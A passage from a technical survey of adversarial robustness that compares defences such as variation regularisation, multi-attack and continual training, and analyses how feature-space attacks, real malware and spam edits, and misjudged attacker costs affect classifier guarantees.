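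Experiments with random linear extractors fit this reasoning. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured growth factors of about 21 for inputs with 25 features and about 39 for inputs with 100 features. The scaling argument gives limits of 25 and 50, respectively.

They acknowledge that they have no such proof for neural networks. A network's output can stay constant across the source set around every image but change sharply just outside it, and a class that includes such networks has no expansion function. However, they found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation of 315 saved networks from 15 training runs. This bound might not hold for other networks.

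The resulting bounds are also loose. For one network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the fitted line predicted a cross-entropy loss of up to 12.85 when the budget doubled, but the measured loss was 2.44. In two other cases, the predicted limit was below the measured loss, by 0.02 and 0.35, which means one of the estimates behind it must have been too low. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal may have underestimated variation, because it is a maximum and they search for it with PGD, which can miss the largest value. None of the predictions guarantees any accuracy, because all of them exceed 0.69, the lowest cross-entropy loss at which an error can occur.

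### Variation regularisation

The theory does suggest a training method. Variation regularisation adds an estimate of the source variation to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} l(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{z,z'\in S(x_i)}\|h(z)-h(z')\|_2\Big].$$

For the second term, PGD changes two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, the features are the class scores. A larger $\lambda$ penalises variation more heavily.

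Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. They tested it against larger $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes, StAdv (which slightly shifts the positions of pixels) and Recolor (which shifts colours). They counted an image as correct under a new attack only if both that attack and the training attack failed on it.

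| Test | Adversarial training | With variation regularisation, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Source: $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| $\ell_2$, 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| StAdv | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| Recolor | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| Union of all attacks | 2.48% | 12.59% |

Regularisation raised accuracy on the union of attacks by about 10 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 10. Most of the gain came from higher accuracy under StAdv. Recolor caused no errors beyond those the source attack already caused, and accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks did not improve. Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, with union accuracy averaging 2.16% without regularisation and 13.35% with it.

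The 12.59% figure is somewhat too high, because attacks in a separate evaluation of the same regularised network reduced its union accuracy to 10.58%.

The method can take three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. A faster version with one PGD step kept most of the benefit when the source was an $\ell_2$ attack, reaching 10.09% on the union compared with 11.77% for the full method.

Choosing a better training attack can help more than regularisation. Perceptual adversarial training allows any change within a set distance under LPIPS, a measure that uses another network's features to approximate what people notice. With a limit of 0.5, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 2.1% accuracy on a similar union of attacks, and variation regularisation raised this to 24.9%. Doubling the limit to 1 raised accuracy to 27.8% without regularisation, and adding regularisation then raised it only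 to 28.8%.

### Training on several kinds of attack

A defender who knows several kinds of attack can use their union as the source threat model. In MAX training, the defender runs every attack on each image and trains on the most damaging result. In the same tests by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, this gave a ResNet-18 a union accuracy of 27.23% and a clean accuracy of 77.81%, both higher than the regularised network's. Knowing the attacks in advance helped here, but it did not help every network. On a larger one, MAX training reached a union accuracy of only 4.98%, possibly because training was too short.

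Even an exact bound for a union of attacks does not cover their combinations. Suppose a spam message scores 4, and the spammer can lower the score by 3.5 either by adding words or by misspelling "prize". Either edit alone leaves the message blocked at 0.5, but both together lower the score to $-3$. The defender has to include combined edits in the source explicitly.

Average accuracy can also hide weaknesses. If a network has 60% accuracy against each of two attacks, its accuracy against an attacker who can use either could be from 20% to 60%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, against several norms. Accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points below the $\ell_\infty$ figure, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

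Union accuracy remains low even when training includes all the norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) chooses among several specialised networks for each input. It was tested against $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the last of which limit the total size of the changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, the figures were 39.65% and 37.52%.

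MAX training takes more computation as attacks are added, because the defender must compute every attack for every image. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses one of 21 attacks at each step, favouring those that have recently improved robustness most. The attacks cover three norms and changes such as simulated fog, snow and blur. For a CIFAR-10 network previously trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, ten further passes through the data with this method raised average accuracy under attack from 33.51% to 51.79% and clean accuracy from 82.90% to 85.26%.

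Computing all 21 attacks at every step took about 20 times as long and gave almost the same average accuracy. Choosing attacks at random gave 51.41%, which differed from the adaptive method's result by about as much as results varied between runs. These are weighted averages, so they do not show how many images the classifier labels correctly under all 21 attacks.

Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. When Wang, Wei and colleagues briefly trained the network on one attack at a time, training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the others, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to norm attacks. In the full method, accuracy under norm attacks fell slightly as they added more attack types.

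### Updating a classifier when a new attack appears

Defenders often learn of an attack only after deployment. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that defences should then recover quickly instead of trying to withstand every attack from the start. They set one limit on the error rate for known attacks and allow a higher one for a short period after a new attack appears. By the end of that period, the defender must have updated the classifier to meet the lower limit on both old and new attacks.

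Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They trained a network on $\ell_2$ attacks and then introduced StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and Recolor in turn, with ten passes through the data for each update. Their regulariser penalises the largest distance an attack can move the class scores from those of the original image. The table shows accuracy after the initial training, after the StAdv update and after the last update. The union always covers all four attacks, including any the defender has not yet seen.

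| Latest attack | Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Ordinary | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| $\ell_2$ | Regularised | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |
| StAdv | Newest attack only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| StAdv | Newest only, regularised | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 21.14% |
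| StAdv | MAX on known attacks | 83.73% | 57.07% | 58.67% | 12.51% | 49.03% | 12.36% |
| Recolor | Newest attack only | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| Recolor | Newest only, regularised | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |
| Recolor | MAX on known attacks | 83.64% | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% |

Training only on StAdv lowered the network's accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks by 24 points, and regularisation reduced the drop to under 8. But regularisation did not prevent forgetting over a longer sequence of updates. After three updates, each on only the newest attack, the regularised network's accuracy on the union of attacks was 19.20%, down from 31.27% before any update. Continuing to train on old attacks helped more than regularisation. MAX updates, which do this, reached 36.02% without regularisation.

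MAX training from scratch on all four attacks did slightly better, at 37.44%, but took 61 hours. The initial training and three MAX updates took about 27 hours in total. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found that training from scratch had a clearer advantage over their regularised updates on two other image collections.

The theory behind their regulariser is weaker than these results suggest. They prove a bound that does not require either threat model to contain the other. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the average largest distances that two attacks can move the class scores, and suppose the first attack causes the greater loss. Apart from sampling error,

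$$R_1-R_2\ \le\ K_l\,(A_1+A_2).$$

They infer that reducing either distance should narrow the gap, but the bound holds without $A_2$. If the weaker attacker may leave an image unchanged, $R_2$ is at least the loss on unaltered images, so the gap is at most $K_lA_1$. When the new attack is more damaging, regularising against the known attack directly reduces only $A_2$. It helps against the new attack only if $A_1$ also falls, which again requires something like an expansion function.

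How well regularisation works depends on the attacks. In another experiment, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks on a single norm attack and tested them on 12 kinds of attack. The best regularised network in their comparison classified 8.36% of inputs correctly under all 12, compared with 1.31% without regularisation.

Forgetting can also occur when the new attack is mainly a new search method. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, trained networks on a sequence of seven attacks that included FGSM, PGD and Square Attack. With the same budget, these three search the same set of pixel changes, so a network that resisted the worst change in that set would resist all three without separate updates. Ordinary updates nevertheless weakened the defence against earlier attacks. Their method keeps separate routing components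 for each attack. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its accuracy against each of the seven attacks was between 60.7% and 64.1%, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for an earlier method designed for such sequences.

In all these update experiments, the defender has the new attack program and can generate as many training examples as needed. Dai, Xiang and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment and must infer from them what else the attacker could change.

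## Attacks on feature vectors compared with attacks on real files and messages

Malware authors edit programs and spammers edit messages, but the classifier receives only a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the program or message. Most defences simulate attacks by changing those numbers directly. This makes little difference for images, because an image consists of its pixel values. For software, text and network traffic, a changed vector may not correspond to any working file, message or flow, and one edit to a real file can change hundreds of features.

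### Why defenders attack the vector

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe the difference using a feature map $\varphi$, which turns an object $z$ into a vector $x=\varphi(z)$. A feature-space attacker looks for a vector $x'$ that the classifier mislabels, while a problem-space attacker edits the object itself, which changes its features. The attacker must be able to make the edits, and the edited object must still do its job, look plausible to a person, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code.

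For software, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse and no gradient, so the attacker has to edit the file, check that it still works, extract its features and try again, which is slow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that AIMED, which edits Windows programs and tests them in a sandbox, took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, attacking 5,000 files once would take about 63 hours with AIMED and 10 seconds with PGD. Attacks on real objects also need separate tools for each kind of object, since, according to *CaFA* (2025), no known technique generates such attacks across domains.

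### Impossible vectors and oversized edits

The simulated attacker can be too strong because it can produce feature vectors that no real traffic could have. Suppose a botnet detector uses the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections of 200 bytes make 2,000 bytes, so an attack cannot lower the total to 1,500 in real traffic without changing at least one of the other two features. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives the same warning about network-flow records. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) treat their own feature-space attacks on intrusion detectors as evidence of a weak model, but do not conclude that an attacker could send such traffic. Writing the attack out as real traffic can also weaken it. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026),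 altered traffic lost some of its effect after the researchers saved it to a file and read it back.

The same attacker can also be weaker than a real one, because defenders usually limit the size of the change. A small change keeps an image looking the same, but Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that victims do not look at a program's bytes. Malware authors can change as much as they like if the program still works. Real edits also change features the attacker was not targeting, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A spammer who pastes in a news paragraph to add "meeting" may also add forty other words. A defender who assumes that spammers add at most five words has ruled out this easy edit.

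### When robustness carries over to real attacks

Let $E(z)$ be the set of working objects that the attacker can make from a malicious object $z$, including $z$ itself. Suppose that the vectors of all these objects lie in the set used in training:

$$\{\varphi(z'):z'\in E(z)\}\ \subseteq\ S(\varphi(z))\qquad\text{for every malicious } z .$$

Then, as for any target threat model that the source contains,

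$$\max_{z'\in E(z)} l\big(f_\beta(\varphi(z')),+1\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(\varphi(z))} l\big(f_\beta(x'),+1\big).$$

Averaging over malicious objects shows that the worst-case risk from real attacks is at most the worst-case risk from feature-space attacks, provided that $S$ contains the feature vector of every real edit. If $S$ also contains vectors that no real edit can produce, the bound still holds but can be too high to be useful.

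Even if $S$ contains a real attack's vector, training may not lower the loss on that vector, because the simulated attacker may always choose a different one.

Gimenez and colleagues build a detector around the containment condition. They assume that the real edits produce a finite set $\Delta$ of feature changes, which do not depend on the program being edited. A linear layer $W$ transforms the features, and training pushes every entry of $W\delta$ to be zero or more for each $\delta$ in $\Delta$. The rest of the detector is monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when one of its inputs rises. After any number of edits,

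$$W(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)=Wx+W\delta_1+\dots+W\delta_k\ \ge\ Wx ,$$

so the score cannot fall, and a file that the detector flagged stays flagged. The guarantee needs no budget.

Suppose a spammer can replace "prize" with "award". The count of "prize" falls by one and the count of "award" rises by one, so a feature that adds the two counts stays the same. If the spammer also starts writing "pr1ze" and $\Delta$ does not include that change, the guarantee no longer applies. Gimenez and colleagues learn the possible changes from examples of attacks, so they call the resulting detector only empirically robust.

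No linear layer is needed if real edits can only raise the features, but many common features don't meet this condition. For example, adding text to a file can lower a letter's share of the text, even though it never lowers the letter's count.

### Four detectors of malicious PDFs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether training on feature vectors protects against attacks on real files. They used four PDF malware detectors, all support vector machines with a non-linear kernel. SL2013 uses 6,087 yes-or-no features and Hidost uses 961 to record which structural elements a file contains. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate that use 135 features of the file's content and metadata. These features are numbers in PDFRate-R and yes-or-no values in PDFRate-B.

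The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, keeps the most promising variants and uses a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. The feature-space attack was the coordinate greedy search with random restarts, which could change any feature for a small penalty. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector with one attack or the other, as RAD does, and then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out of training. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed.

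| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature vectors | Feature vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Feature-space training was enough for both versions of PDFRate, but it left SL2013 and Hidost much weaker than training on EvadeML did. Even where all 100 attacks failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

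A likely explanation for the weak results for SL2013 and Hidost is that the simulated attacker tended to choose attacks that are impossible with real files. A lack of options cannot explain them, because the features are all yes-or-no and the simulated attacker could change any of them, so it could reach every vector that EvadeML could. Suppose a malicious file scores 3, deleting its script would lower the score by 5, and adding either of two harmless objects would lower it by 2. The simulated attacker makes all three changes, and retraining then teaches the detector to flag a file with no script and both objects, which may describe many legitimate PDFs. A real attacker has to keep the script, so he adds only the two objects and gets through with a score of $-1$, using a vector the detector has never trained on.

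### Features that malware has to keep

Tong and colleagues' remedy uses conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. To find them, the researchers deleted each object in a malicious PDF and ran the file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file. If both changes stopped the attack, the object's corresponding feature counted as conserved for that file. Results sometimes differed between files, so they dropped a feature if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

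This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most of them concern embedded scripts or actions that run when the file opens. Ordinary statistical feature selection can miss them because it favors features that separate malicious from legitimate files, and those may be easy to change. When Tong and colleagues used it to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

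They then repeated the feature-space training but barred the simulated attacker from changing the conserved features. In the example, the attacker can no longer delete the script, so it adds the two harmless objects, and the detector trains on the vector a real attacker would produce. Robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Both detectors also did better on ordinary files than after unrestricted feature-space training.

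The choice of which features to fix can greatly affect robustness. Fixing only those that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, gave 100% robustness for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost, which is worse than fixing none. A detector that uses only the conserved features is not a good one. With eight features, SL2013 resisted every EvadeML attack but missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

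Training on a real attack gave little protection against other attacks. When Tong and colleagues tried MalGAN, which only adds features, robustness fell to 0% for most of the detectors that had resisted EvadeML, but stayed at 100% for the detectors trained with conserved features fixed. MalGAN produced feature vectors, not finished PDFs, but an attacker can usually add objects to a file without breaking it.

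Another attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction, which made conserved features appear to be missing from files that still contained them. A detector that used only those features detected none of these attacks. PDFRate-B, trained with the same features held fixed, still resisted 98% of them, although its training had excluded such changes. Containment is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robustness to carry over, since a detector can also resist attacks outside the set by luck or by generalising well.

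### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues made a similar comparison in three domains. For text, they trained language models on DeepWordBug's misspellings and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, they trained on PGD and attacked with FENCE, which changes related features together so the result remains possible. For Windows malware, they attacked with AIMED. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

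| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on the unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
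| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic attacks gave a little protection in text classification, complete protection in botnet detection and almost none in malware detection. The text models did not improve further when trained on four times as many misspelled examples, nor did the malware detector when trained on 6,000 attacked files instead of 1,500.

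Training on PGD worked in the botnet experiment, even though none of the PGD vectors described possible traffic, because both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. The perfect scores should be treated with some caution. FENCE also works on feature vectors, although it is designed so that its results can be turned back into traffic, and the paper's discussion gives 99.70% instead of 100%. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. Given one botnet flow and one normal flow, it ranked the botnet flow as more suspicious only 64% of the time.

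In the malware test, removing impossible vectors did not solve the problem. A third attack, MoEvA2, obeyed all the feature rules the researchers had written down, but training on it gave 75.75%, slightly below ordinary training. MoEvA2 mostly changed features that describe how often each byte value occurs, whereas AIMED also changed many features of the functions a program imports and altered 266 features in every example. PGD had a further disadvantage because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the researchers had to compute the attacks on a separate neural network.

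Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic attacks helps if they move the features in a similar direction, and by a similar amount, to realistic ones. This fits the malware result, where the directions differed and AIMED moved the features much further. It does not explain why training worked better on the botnet data than on text. The two attacks on film reviews were as closely aligned as those on the Neris botnet, and much closer in size, but training gave only partial protection. Coverage is a better explanation, since the misspelled reviews formed tight clusters and the synonym attacks spread well beyond them.

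### A spam filter trained on a model of human evaders

Whether misspellings are unrealistic depends on the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider them unrealistic, partly because a spelling checker removed 87.4% of the successful ones. But in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) paid people to get spam past a filter, and character changes made up over 45% of the edits, while synonyms made up less than 3%. Some of the character changes were probably different words with similar spellings, but many were deliberate misspellings.

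The researchers recruited 265 participants online. In each task, a participant edited one of ten spam or phishing emails and could submit up to 20 versions. After each one, the participant learned whether it had passed the filter and, if so, how well it scored for staying close to the original. From these submissions, Ke and colleagues built a model of how people edit. For each word the filter used, a separate classifier predicted whether the person would change it next, based on the last two submissions, the feedback and the person's background. Another predicted whether the person would replace a deleted word. In simulation, the model scored an average of 29.9 against the ordinary filter, compared with 26.9 for the real participants.

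Li and colleagues used this model of human behaviour as the attack oracle in RAD. They trained a filter on Enron email and tested it on the edited messages people had submitted for the ten emails. The retrained filter caught considerably more of these messages than an ordinary filter did.

Ten emails are too few to show much more. Even if the filter had caught every version of all ten, it could still fail on up to about a quarter of such emails, at 95% confidence. The thousands of submissions add little because they are versions of the same ten emails. The behaviour model also came from the same experiment, so the test does not show how well the model would predict other people's edits to other emails.

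No one tried to evade the retrained filter either. The participants had edited their messages to get past an earlier filter, which Li and colleagues describe as a support vector machine but Ke and colleagues report was naive Bayes. With feedback from the new filter, the participants might have found other edits. Li and colleagues also ran a larger test on Enron email, but the behaviour model produced the attacks for both training and testing, so the result measures robustness to the model's attacks rather than to attacks by people.

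### Newer evidence from malware detection

Training on real edits can still leave gaps if the attack program uses only a few of them. *REPLICANT* compared its attack program, also called REPLICANT, with one called APG. Both could make exactly the same changes to Android apps, but APG always picks the edit that looks best at each step, while REPLICANT learns by trial and error and tries more varied sequences. Detectors trained on APG's attacks still missed 35.6% of APG's attacks and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. Detectors trained on REPLICANT's attacks missed 16.3% and 9.9%, respectively. Both programs produced working apps, so the difference came from how much of the range of possible attacks the training covered.

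Feature-space attacks and file edits can also require different defences. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied Windows detectors that adapt each month to new malware. Adversarial training on the original data was essential for resisting PGD, a feature-space attack. The same training added little protection against MalGuise, which edits the program file, and severely reduced the detection of ordinary malware. The undefended detector was weak against PGD but already resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, so testing it only with PGD would have overstated the danger from MalGuise. An Android competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) scores the two kinds of robustness on separate tracks.

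A real attack may also bypass the features that the defender is protecting. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that Gmail's malware detection relies partly on a neural network that identifies file types, and that changing a few bytes of a file could mislead this network. A certificate for the malware classifier's feature vector would not cover such an attack. The set $E(z)$ has to contain every edit that can get a file through the whole system, including the steps that decide how to examine it.

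## When the attacker's costs are guessed wrong

A defender who has listed every edit that could get a message through must still predict which edits attackers will think worth making. That depends on what each edit costs the attackers and what they gain by getting through, and the defender usually has to guess both. Most of the theory about wrong guesses comes from strategic classification, which studies how people such as loan and college applicants adjust their features to suit a classifier.

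### Strategic response

A strategic response is a change that people make to their own features because the gain from a better classification exceeds the cost of the change. In the notation of the spam filter, the sender of a message $x$ responds to the filter with

$$x(\beta)=\arg\max_{x'}\Big[\,u\cdot\mathbf 1\{f_\beta(x')\le 0\}-c(x',x)\Big],$$

where $u$ is the value of getting through and the indicator is 1 if the filter lets $x'$ through. Senders leave a message alone if it already gets through, or if every edit that would get it through costs $u$ or more.

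This is the familiar spammer who looks for the lowest-cost evasion within a budget, here the gain $u$. In the risk that RAD limits, only malicious senders edit their messages, but in strategic classification all senders do. For example, a shop will also remove suspicious phrases if the filter blocks its newsletter.

Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score and blocks scores above a threshold $t$. Senders can alter their messages to lower the score, and $m$ is the largest drop that is worth its cost to them. Every message that originally scored $t+m$ or less then gets through. If the defender knows $m$, these alterations don't reduce accuracy, because the defender can lower the threshold to compensate. For example, to let through exactly the messages that originally scored 5 or less, the defender sets the threshold at $5-m$. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic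 Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that the same shift works for any linear classifier if the defender knows how far people can move.

A defender who assumes a reach of $\hat m$ sets the threshold at $5-\hat m$. If the true reach is $m$, messages that originally scored up to $5+m-\hat m$ get through, so the filter's effective threshold is off by exactly the error in the assumed reach.

### A small error that ruins accuracy

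Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study what a defender can guarantee when they must commit to one classifier before seeing any responses. They consider costs $c(x',x)=\phi(\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|)$, where $\phi$ is nondecreasing and the cost matrix $\Sigma$ sets how costly each feature is to change.

Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any two costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ with different matrices, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and one half. There is then a distribution of inputs on which some linear classifier makes no errors under $c_1$ and some linear classifier makes no errors under $c_2$. But on that distribution, every classifier that makes no errors under $c_1$ has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ under $c_2$, and every classifier that makes no errors under $c_2$ has an error rate of $1-\varepsilon$ under $c_1$. The printed theorem ends with "under $c_2$", which would give the same classifier two different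 error rates under the same cost. The proof shows this is a misprint for $c_1$.

Suppose 10% of mail is legitimate and scores 4.8, and the rest is spam and scores 5.2. If senders can lower their scores by up to 3, legitimate mail can get down to 1.8 and spam to 2.2, so a threshold of 2 separates the two perfectly. If they can lower their scores by only 2.5, legitimate mail can get down to 2.3 and spam to 2.7, and the perfect threshold is 2.5.

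A defender who assumes a reach of 3 when the true reach is 2.5 uses a threshold of 2. Legitimate mail cannot get below 2.3, so the filter blocks all of it, and the error rate is 10%. A defender who assumes 2.5 when the true reach is 3 uses a threshold of 2.5. All the spam can get down to 2.2 and pass the filter, so the error rate is 90%. Other thresholds that are perfect under the wrong assumption fail in the same way, because the two groups are only 0.4 apart and the assumed reach is off by 0.5.

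However small the error in the cost, there is a distribution whose two groups are closer together than the resulting error in the attacker's reach. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that holds for all distributions, but the gap between groups may be much wider in a particular defender's data.

### How much a wrong cost adds for Gaussian classes

Theorem 3.2 considers a distribution that nobody has chosen to cause trouble. The two classes are equally common, and each is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance from each class's mean to the midpoint between them, and let $e$ be the error in the assumed reach, measured as a distance along the line through the two means. The wrong cost then adds

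$$\Phi\Big(\frac{D}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\left[\Phi\Big(\frac{D-e}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{D+e}{\sigma}\Big)\right]$$

to the error rate, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. The formula follows from the shift in the effective threshold. Moving the threshold by $e$ causes more errors in one class and fewer in the other, but the increase is larger than the decrease.

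The table gives the result when each mean is 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, so that the means are 4 apart.

| Error in reach, in standard deviations | Added error, in percentage points | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 46.6 | 48.9% |

For these classes, a small error in reach does almost no harm, but when the cost of editing is low, a small error in cost can produce a large error in reach. Suppose getting through is worth 1. If moving one standard deviation costs 0.20, the sender can move up to 5 standard deviations before the cost exceeds the gain. If it costs 0.25, the limit is 4. Here, misjudging the cost by 0.05 adds 5.7 points to the error rate. If the costs were 2.00 and 2.05, the same mistake would change the reach by about 0.01 standard deviations and add almost nothing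 to the error rate.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also show that the problem can grow quickly with the number of features. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features, and a unit change to the $k$-th costs $1/\sqrt k$, so some features cost much less to change than others. Each class mean is at distance 1 from the midpoint, every feature contributes equally to that distance, and the standard deviation is 0.03. If the defender knew the costs exactly, the filter would make practically no errors. The attacker's true reach is 22.4, but a defender who underestimates every cost by 5% assumes 23.5. This overestimate of nearly 1.2 is larger than the distance from the midpoint to either mean, so the filter blocks practically all legitimate mail and its error rate is 50%.

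### Why it is not always safe to assume cheap edits

The defender in that example assumed that spammers could do more than they really could, which is safe for a filter like RAD's. When only malicious senders respond, assuming lower costs gives the simulated attacker every evasion available to the real one, so by the containment rule the defender's count of possible errors is still an upper bound. The filter may block more legitimate mail than necessary, but the defender can see this during training because legitimate messages do not change.

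When legitimate senders respond too, some of their responses correct the filter's mistakes. A defender who assumes a reach of 3 sets a strict threshold of 2 and relies on legitimate senders to edit their messages down from 4.8. If they can only get down to 2.3, the filter blocks mail that the defender expected it to let through. The training error is zero, but the true error rate is 10%. Overestimating the reach overstates both the harm from spammers and the help from legitimate senders, so the estimated risk is not an upper bound on the true risk.

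How much this matters for real mail depends on who sends it. Companies that send newsletters have a reason to test their messages against filters, but people writing to friends probably never do.

### Retraining against the wrong cost function

Experiments with RAD seem to show the opposite. Li and colleagues tested it on Enron email with yes-or-no word features. The defender retrained against the exponential cost function, while the attacker used a quadratic cost function in one test and, in another, one that assigns a low cost to replacing a word with an equivalent. They present the results as graphs and conclude that retraining is robust to a misspecified cost function. Li and Vorobeychik later reported considerable robustness to several kinds of wrong attacker model.

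The test with the quadratic cost is easier than it sounds, because with yes-or-no features both costs depend only on the number of changes. For any given number, attackers with either cost prefer the changes that lower the score most, so they can disagree only about how many to make, and they may not disagree much about that. The quadratic cost rises by the same amount with every change, because the squared distance between two yes-or-no vectors is the number of features that differ. The exponential cost rises almost as evenly when $\lambda=0.5$, with each of the first five changes adding between 0.34 and 0.38. The two costs differ more when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda=1$, the first change adds 1.4 to the exponential cost and the fourth adds 2.0.

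Low-cost substitutions are a harder test because they change which edits the attacker prefers. Li and Vorobeychik also found that these substitutions greatly increase the errors of ordinary classifiers, and more so when the attacker has more substitutes to choose from. That retraining remained effective against them is therefore more notable.

These experiments are compatible with Theorem 3.1 because the theorem's distribution depends on the two costs, whereas the Enron messages were not arranged to make a particular wrong guess harmful. If the gap between spam and legitimate mail is wide enough, one filter can work under both costs.

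The theorem also holds only if both groups respond. If only spammers do, and one set of costs is lower than the other for every edit, then a filter with no errors under the lower costs also has none under the higher costs. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false in this case. Underestimating how much spammers will edit is still dangerous, as in the phrase-counting filter, where RAD's simulated spammer removed one phrase and the real one removed two.

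The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution, while Li and colleagues measured performance on one collection of email under a few wrong cost functions. Their results are good evidence about mistakes like the ones they tested, but a cost function that differed more from the defender's could reduce performance more.

A classifier trained for the wrong cost can do no better than guessing when everyone responds to it. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) simulated responses using real data on members of a social network, in a sample balanced so that half were spammers. A classifier trained without accounting for responses was 81% accurate when nobody responded and about 54% accurate when people did. An earlier algorithm by Hardt and colleagues assumes a linear cost, under which any change that does not raise a particular weighted sum of the features is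 free. It was about 69% accurate when the true cost was almost linear, but its accuracy soon fell to 50% as Levanon and Rosenfeld mixed in a quadratic cost. Their own method, trained with the correct mixture, reached about 80% once the quadratic part made up at least a fifth of the cost. The two methods differ in more than the assumed cost, so the wrong cost may not explain the whole gap.

### Minimising the worst risk over a set of costs

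A defender who does not trust any single guess can choose a set $\mathcal C$ of plausible costs and minimise the highest risk that any of them produces:

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ R_c(\beta).$$

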